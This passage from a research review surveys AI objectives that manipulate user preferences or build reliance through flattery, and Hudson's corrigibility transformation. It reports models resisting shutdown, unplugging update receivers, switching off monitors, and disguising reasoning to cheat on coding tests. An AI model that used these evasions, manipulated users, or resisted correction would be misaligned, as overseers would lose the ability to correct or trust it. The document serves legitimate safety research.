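The real-time objective can even favour influence that the person would reject in every state. In another of the paper's examples, the person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in one state, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 in the other. The person always prefers inaction, but influence moves them into the state with the higher scores. Over five steps, the system can collect 85 by influencing them until the last step, compared with 25 by never influencing them.

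The myopic objective removes this kind of investment, but it allows influence that increases reward immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click today but loses the user's trust later. A longer horizon would account for that loss, and Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon might also make it worthwhile to encourage addictive habits. The constrained objective forbids every change in the person's preferences that would not have happened anyway, including the changes that a tutor or a therapy chatbot is meant to cause.

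**Final preferences.** Under this objective, disapproval along the way doesn't matter as long as the person approves at the end. It favours converting Bob even when the system acts only once, because Bob as a believer scores that action at 100, whereas Bob as a sceptic would have scored inaction at 10. Carroll and colleagues say this resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, since people rate an answer after it may have persuaded or flattered them.

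**Initial or natural preferences.** The recommender with a frozen user model belongs in this category. Neither objective gives the system a reason to change Bob's preferences merely so that he will rate it more highly. But both allow influence that the original preferences favour, even when the person comes to regret the result. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although writing poetry would make him miserable. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though every step is worth −10 by his new preferences. The natural-shifts objective gives the same result, because he would have kept the ambition without the assistant.

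Judging by natural shifts allows for changes that would have happened anyway. If Bob starts as a believer, he would become a sceptic after one step without the system. The best five-step plan is therefore to show him one conspiracy theory and then stop, which scores 100 + 4 × 10 = 140. But if the system replans at every step, treating Bob's present state as the starting point, it never stops, because each new plan begins by showing him another conspiracy theory.

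The privileged objective works if the designers pick the right set of preferences, but it includes no method for picking them. Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD (UD stands for unambiguous desirability), permits a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could have. The agent must then choose a permitted policy that no other permitted policy improves on under some preferences without being worse under others. Bob's sceptical preferences rule out every plan that includes a conspiracy theory.

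### Holding a person to old preferences

The initial objective protects Bob only because he starts as a sceptic. If he starts as a believer, showing him conspiracies scores 500 over five steps and doing nothing scores −500. If he then happens to lose interest, another conspiracy theory is still worth 100 by the preferences he started with, so the system shows him one and he becomes a believer again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Periodically retraining the reward model may not help, because a person the system has kept in one state will express the same preferences again.

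An agent can also have a motive to prevent the change. The paper describes a cooking game in which a robot helps a human player. The player cares about the score, and also gets up to 1 point of enjoyment for each task, divided between putting onions in pots and delivering plates. At first the player enjoys only plates. But doing a task makes the player like it more, and adding a single onion would split the enjoyment equally between the two tasks. The player would then spend more time on onions and deliver fewer plates. A robot that judges the game by the player's initial preferences therefore tries to block the first onion, even when adding it would raise the score.

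The player would have changed in an ordinary way, by trying something and enjoying it. The robot protects the player's tastes because the player's later actions depend on them, much as a TI-considering agent protects its reward function because its own later actions depend on that function. Those tastes still affect the state of the game through the player's behaviour, even when the preferences used to judge the outcome are fixed.

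A TI-ignoring agent, which plans at each step with the preferences of that moment, would avoid part of the problem. If Bob lost his beliefs on his own, it would stop showing him conspiracies. But as long as he held them, it would keep showing him the material that sustained them. The robot in the kitchen would also still have a reason to block the first onion.

### Whether every objective fails

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Bob's case alone does not establish this, since five of the eight protect him when he starts as a sceptic. In a second example with the same numbers, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100,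 and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

Because the two cases are mathematically identical, any objective that keeps conspiracy theories from Bob also leaves Diana on the couch. No formula that uses only these numbers, whether or not it is among the eight, can satisfy someone who thinks that Bob needs protection and Diana needs a push. This is the paper's strongest argument, but it holds only if the description leaves out whatever makes the cases different, such as what each person thinks about being influenced in that way. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but doubt that designers could capture all such information in practice. They also grant that nudging Diana may be paternalistic.

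The evidence that the safer objectives are too cautious is more mixed. The constrained objective leads to inaction in all five cases for which the paper tabulates the best policies, and ParetoUD does so in four. But ParetoUD can allow action when a person's possible preferences agree on enough. In another example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor's two possible future selves disagree about which career is better, but both consider staying stuck the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career.

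The examples are small and show that each objective can fail, but not how often. They also assume that the designers know every possible set of preferences and how each one arises, so the remaining disagreement is harder to attribute to missing data. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) likewise concludes that alignment has no definite target until someone decides which of a person's changing preferences should count. Designers may still find an acceptable rule for a single application, much as people help friends whose tastes change.

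### An adviser that gains by being trusted

An agent can also gain influence over people without changing what they want. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an AI adviser that can only talk. A person might check its driving directions at first, stop checking because they are usually right, and a year later be unable to find the way alone.

The model writes ε_t for the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. Each message changes this share:

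ε_(t+1) = (1 − δ) ε_t + η (1 − ε_t),

where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The adviser's reward is the user's approval, which has one part for the content of the message and another, α ε_t, for reliance, because users who already defer to the adviser question its answers less. At each step the adviser can give its most helpful answer, for which η is 0, or send a more flattering or engaging message that builds reliance but loses c in immediate approval.

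Building reliance is therefore an investment. Suppose reliance starts at 0 and doesn't fade, and each later round counts for γ times as much as the one before. One cultivating message costs c now and brings α η in every later round, so it pays if

α η γ / (1 − γ) > c, or equivalently γ > c / (α η + c).

With α = 1 and c = η = 0.1, the threshold is 0.5. Each message adds less than the last because less of the person's behaviour is left to change, so the adviser eventually stops sending them.

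| Patience, γ | Reliance at which another cultivating message no longer pays |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | Never pays |
| 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 |

The same reward thus produces an adviser that is harmless in short relationships but manipulative in long ones. If flattery doesn't reduce immediate approval, c is 0 and any patience is enough to make the adviser manipulative. Checking at launch that users ignore most of the advice gives no protection, because the adviser's own messages later lead them to follow more of it.

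Suppose an outside rule caps reliance at 0.2, and γ is 0.9. The adviser still gives up 0.1 to send the first cultivating message and gets back 0.9. The second message returns 0.81 and brings reliance to 0.19. A third could add at most 0.01 to reliance, which is worth 0.09, less than the 0.1 the adviser would give up, so it stops after two. The cap limits how much reliance the adviser cultivates but doesn't remove its motive to cultivate it. With these numbers, removing the motive would require a cap of about 0.01.

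A cap limits how much control the person loses from then on. In Oberman's smallest example, the person values a hard task at 1 and an easy one at 0, and the adviser steers them towards the easy one. A cap of 0.2 limits the loss to 0.2 per round. But a cap cannot undo past harm. If following the advice once causes permanent harm, and the person follows it 20% of the time, they have about a 1% chance of still being safe after 20 rounds.

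Erasing the adviser's influence at regular intervals affects the motive more directly, because a cultivating message needs time to return more than its cost. With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, one such message at the start of a 15-round session returns 0.097, just under its cost of 0.1. In a 16-round session it returns 0.102, so the adviser sends it. Resets do not limit the reliance that a trusting user brings to each session, and they remove the memory that makes an assistant useful.

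Oberman calls the reliance equation a caricature, and the model's premise that reliance raises approval is assumed rather than measured. The model also holds the person's goals fixed, and changes in those goals are left to future work. Within the model, an adviser never cultivates reliance if α is 0, however patient it is. Designers could produce the same effect by scoring each message as a user with no reliance on the adviser would have rated it. This would be another frozen user model, and it would have to predict those ratings even if the real user had since come to rely on the adviser.

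## Scoring actions as if updates were refused, with a small bonus for accepting them

An agent's goal needs replacing when a user's preferences change or when designers find that they specified the goal badly. Under several of the earlier designs, the agent is at best indifferent to this change. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a method meant to give the agent a slight preference for accepting it. The method turns almost any goal into a new one that favours the same ordinary actions but also favours accepting updates. An update can be a new goal or an order to shut down, and it must arrive through a designated channel, such as a particular button or code phrase.

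### A choice that comes with every action

With each ordinary action a, the agent also chooses whether to accept (i = 1) or refuse (i = 0) any update that arrives during that action. Refusing actually leaves the goal unchanged. Hudson's post *defining corrigible and useful goals* likens giving the agent this choice to relabelling the "Shutdown" button "Please Shut Down".

Let Q(s, a, i) be the total future reward that the agent expects under its old goal. The new reward is

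R_C(s, a, i) = Q(s, a, 0) + δ × i,

where δ is a positive bonus. The 0 means that the agent scores every action as if it refused updates, even when it accepts them. The agent optimises this reward myopically.

Myopia alone would not stop the agent from resisting updates, because a reward of Q(s, a, i) would be lower for actions that let an update through. Using the value for refusal in both cases makes the agent indifferent, and the small bonus δ then makes it prefer to accept.

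In the earlier case, an agent expects 10 if it keeps its goal and 2 if an update replaces it, and there is a 50% chance of an update. The agent can work normally, or it can first unplug the receiver and lose 1 by doing so. The bonus δ is 0.1.

| Ordinary action | Choice about updates | Value under the old goal | Score under the new goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | Refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Work normally | Accept | 6 | 10.1 |
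| Unplug the receiver | Refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the receiver | Accept | 9 | 9.1 |

An agent with the old goal that could not refuse updates would score 6 for working and 9 for unplugging the receiver, so it would unplug it. If it can refuse without penalty, working scores 1 more than unplugging, so it has no reason to unplug. The new goal keeps that gap and adds 0.1 to both scores if the agent accepts updates.

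The size of the bonus doesn't affect the choice between ordinary actions, because every action can earn it. A compensated agent, by contrast, must receive exactly as much as it loses. Errors in the estimate of Q can lead the agent to choose a bad ordinary action, but they don't weaken its preference for accepting updates, because the same estimate appears in the scores for accepting and refusing.

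### The paths it cuts and adds

In a causal diagram, the agent now makes two decisions at the first step, which are the ordinary action, A_1, and the choice about updates, I_1. It has two utilities, the forecast V_1 = Q(s, a, 0) and the bonus B_1. As in MONA, later rewards are no longer utilities.

| Path | What the agent would be doing | Gives the agent a motive? |
|---|---|---|
| A_1 → θ_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R_3 | Protecting its goal so that its later self pursues it | No |
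| I_1 → θ_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R_3 | Refusing an update for the same reason | No |
| A_1 → V_1 | Doing what the old goal would favour if updates had no effect | Yes, a new path |
| I_1 → B_1 | Accepting updates | Yes, a new path |

The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so the action cannot change that reward. This closes the path A_1 → θ_2 → R_2, which MONA leaves open. The agent could still tamper if the forecast that sets its reward rated tampering highly, for example because the forecasting system had learned to predict the reward a tampered reward function would give. Hudson expects training to discourage this, especially if designers switch the agent between several goals.

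### What the proof requires

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same if updates through the designated channel had no effect. The transformed goal meets this definition because it scores actions as if updates were refused. Hudson also proves that, until the first update signal, an agent with the transformed goal does as well by the old goal as an agent that pursues the old goal directly. According to the 2026 conference version of *Corrigibility Transformation*, no corrigible goal performs better.

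These results assume that the old goal includes no value for its own survival. The performance comparison also assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions the same way whichever goal the agent has. Hudson thinks that if that second assumption is false, the transformed agent will probably benefit, because people may cooperate more readily with an agent they can correct.

The most important assumption is that refusing an update doesn't lower the agent's score. If each refusal lowered it by 4, working normally and refusing would be worth 8 on average. Unplugging the receiver would still be worth 9, because there would be no update to refuse, so the transformed agent would unplug it. It would also do so if refusing carried no penalty but failed 30% of the time, since working and refusing would then be worth 8.8. Hudson suggests making the forecast as if every refusal succeeds.

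Blocking the channel, however, has to use some resources. If unplugging the receiver used none, both actions would score 10.1 and the agent might do either. If unplugging it saved a little electricity, the agent would prefer to unplug it. The bonus doesn't prevent this, because the agent receives it for choosing to accept updates, even if none can reach it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) recommends building the agent and its button so that pressing or disabling the button would take substantial physical resources, which the agent would rather spend on its task.

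### Learning the forecast

In anything but a very simple environment, nobody can calculate Q exactly. Hudson's algorithm trains a neural network with two outputs: an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates Q. At each time step:

1. The actor chooses an ordinary action and whether to accept updates.
2. If it accepts, the training program goes through the experiences stored since the last accepted update. For each one, it samples several actions the agent could take next, asks the critic for their values with updates refused, and adds δ to those that accept.
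3. The program makes actions with above-average scores more likely. It also corrects the critic, using the reward the agent received and the estimated value of the next state.
4. The agent carries out its chosen action and stores the result.

If the actor refuses updates, the second and third steps wait, because training is itself a way of changing the agent's goal.

When no update arrives, accepting and refusing lead to the same outcome, so the critic can learn about refusal from either choice. When an update does arrive, the critic can learn what follows a refusal only if the refusal is honoured. Designers must therefore honour some refusals, so the agent will sometimes ignore a legitimate correction. The post suggests deciding at random, separately for each action, whether to honour a refusal, so that people can repeat an important request. If 1% of requests failed, two in a row would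 fail once in 10,000 attempts. Hudson conjectures that the failure rate could drop to zero over time.

A reader of the post objected that the critic first has to learn the values of the old, incorrigible goal, which might take so many steps that the learning would be safe only in a simulation. Hudson replied that a pretrained model with a good understanding of the world would learn faster, and that the difficulty applies to training advanced agents in general.

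### Two shutdown tiles

Hudson first tested the method on a grid where the agent has to cross two tiles to reach a goal worth 32. Each tile shuts the agent down 90% of the time unless the agent first presses a button to disable that tile. One tile is a designated channel, so the agent can also refuse its signal. The other represents improper interference. The agent is meant to disable only the improper tile and accept shutdown from the designated one.

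Hudson trained five kinds of agent 64 times each. Two received an extra reward, either 2 or 128, whenever they actually shut down through the designated channel. Another could not refuse shutdown. The transformed agent had a δ of 8.

| Agent | Accepted shutdown, both tiles active | Disabled the designated tile, both active | Reached the goal, designated tile already off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6% | 11% | 98% |
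| Reward of 2 for shutdown | 6% | 11% | 97% |
| Reward of 128 for shutdown | 9% | 11% | 98% |
| Unable to refuse | 0% | 63% | 63% |
| Transformed | 89% | 3% | 100% |

The designated tile sends a shutdown signal only 90% of the time, and the transformed agent accepted nearly every signal. The agent that could not refuse often disabled the tile instead, as the theory predicts.

The agent offered 128 for shutting down had more to gain from shutdown than from reaching the goal, yet it rarely accepted. Its best strategy was to keep stepping back onto the tile until a signal came. Hudson had first trained every agent on examples that refused shutdown, and this one apparently never unlearned refusing. Its low acceptance rate therefore reflects how hard the behaviour was to learn and does not show that the reward was too small.

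### Why the transformed agent picks so little fruit

In the second experiment, the agent earns 1 for each fruit it picks, ripe or unripe. Some unripe fruit is supervised. Picking it sends an update signal 90% of the time, and accepting the update replaces the agent with one that picks only ripe fruit. These are the average results on the grid with the most fruit:

| Agent | Ripe | Unripe, unsupervised | Unripe, supervised | Refused updates | Accepted updates |
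|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.1 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 94.8% | 5.1% |
| Small reward for being updated | 8.1 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 94.8% | 5.1% |
| Large reward for being updated | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0% | 96.4% |
| Unable to refuse | 5.4 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 0% | 30.0% |
| Transformed | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0% | 97.7% |

The transformed agent collects about a tenth as much fruit as the standard agent because its run ends when it accepts an update, usually after two or three steps. If each supervised fruit has a 90% chance of sending a signal, an agent that always accepts picks about 1.1 of them (1/0.9) on average before its run ends. The totals are therefore a poor measure of how well it pursued the old goal. The agent that could not refuse lasted longer by avoiding supervised fruit, so most of its runs contained no update.

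Hudson used a fairer measure, which compares each agent's choices with those of an agent trained without update signals. The transformed agent's choices were the closest match. The agent with a large reward for being updated also did well, but it often ignored a ripe fruit next to it to look for a supervised one. On the grid with the least fruit, this agent accepted updates 74% of the time, compared with 95% for the transformed agent.

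### Language models and a monitor

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, using 64 programming problems whose tests they could pass only by cheating. He prompted the models to cheat and told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and block the code if it found an intention to cheat, and that disguising their reasoning might help. In one version, the models could also switch the monitor off. In the transformed version, their goal was to act as though they would switch it off, without doing so.

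| Model | Switched off the monitor, ordinary goal | Switched it off, transformed goal | Disguised reasoning, no off switch | Disguised reasoning, ordinary goal with off switch | Disguised reasoning, transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 87.5% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 46.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.8% | 0% | 1.8% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5-Turbo | 100% | 0% | 3.6% | 1.7% | 0% |

The models still cheated on 86% to 97% of the problems under the transformed goal. This is expected, because the method leaves the old goal in place until someone updates it. The monitor, another language model, caught almost every case of cheating in all versions.

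This experiment tests whether models can follow a description of the transformed goal, since Hudson did not train them on the new reward. The prompt also told them not to switch off the monitor, so the drop in disguised reasoning is more informative than how often they switched it off. But that drop came almost entirely from Kimi-K2.5, which disguised its reasoning about as often when it could switch the monitor off as when it could not. Being able to escape monitoring without penalty should have made disguise pointless.

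Results from prompts can also depend heavily on wording. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. Telling the models to comply reduced this to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by other researchers, three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to shut down.

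### Would the agent seek updates?

If the fixed bonus for shutdown is too large, an agent has a reason to seek shutdown. Carey shows that this can happen even when the agent's reward function is correct. Thorstad also discusses Elliott Thornley's theorem that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers one outcome of a shutdown button to the other will act to bring about the outcome it prefers. One condition is that the agent cares only about the results of its actions, regardless of what it did to the button.

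The transformed agent does not meet this condition, because its bonus depends on the choice to accept and not on whether an update follows. It earns the same 0.1 for accepting whether no one contacts it that day or someone replaces its goal, so it would gain nothing extra by provoking an update.

The agent's old goal might still give it a reason to seek an update. For example, an update might make the agent more capable as well as changing its goal. Hudson suggests that in such cases the forecast could use the value of accepting the update or of refusing it, whichever is higher. If accepting the update raised the value of the future from 10 to 12 by the old goal, the agent would then give up anything worth less than 2 to bring the update about.

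### Corrections the channel does not cover

The agent still has a motive to resist updates that don't come through the designated channel. If an engineer planned to pull the power cable instead of using the designated button, the forecast would include that loss, and the agent might give up some reward to prevent it. Hudson intends this, since designers want an agent to resist hackers. Hudson also argues that an agent has less reason to interfere with other methods if it expects people to try the designated channel first, and that people can use that channel to stop any attempt at interference.

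The agent earns the same bonus whether a request comes from the designers or from a thief who has learned the code phrase, so whoever controls the channel controls the agent. The agent also has no reason to guard the phrase, because it forecasts outcomes as if it will refuse whatever the thief sends. Hudson proposes several kinds of signal, including one that shuts the agent down if anyone disrupts the others. That would help if the agent broke a receiver by accident, but would not stop someone with valid credentials.

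People also have to know when to send an update. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give three conditions that together guarantee a person does no worse, on average, than with a neutral outcome. The agent must shut down when asked, ensure that the person asks whenever shutdown would be better than continuing, and keep shutdown itself from doing harm. Hudson's method addresses only the first condition, so the other two depend on the goal that designers choose to transform.

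The third condition is a particular problem because the transformed agent, like a compensated one, may start work that is dangerous to interrupt. Carey and Everitt point out that an agent would prepare for shutdown if it also scored its plans for the case where the shutdown instruction comes, while ignoring its own influence on whether that happens.

The basic method also doesn't ensure that agents the transformed agent builds will accept updates. In Hudson's extension, an agent can refuse updates on behalf of every agent it creates, so it gains nothing by making them resistant. It also receives a penalty for building agents that are not corrigible, and this penalty is larger than any benefit they could bring. Designers would have to identify every action that creates such an agent, and Hudson notes that no complete definition exists of what counts as creating one. The larger the penalty,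 the more the agent would give up to find an action that technically avoids it.
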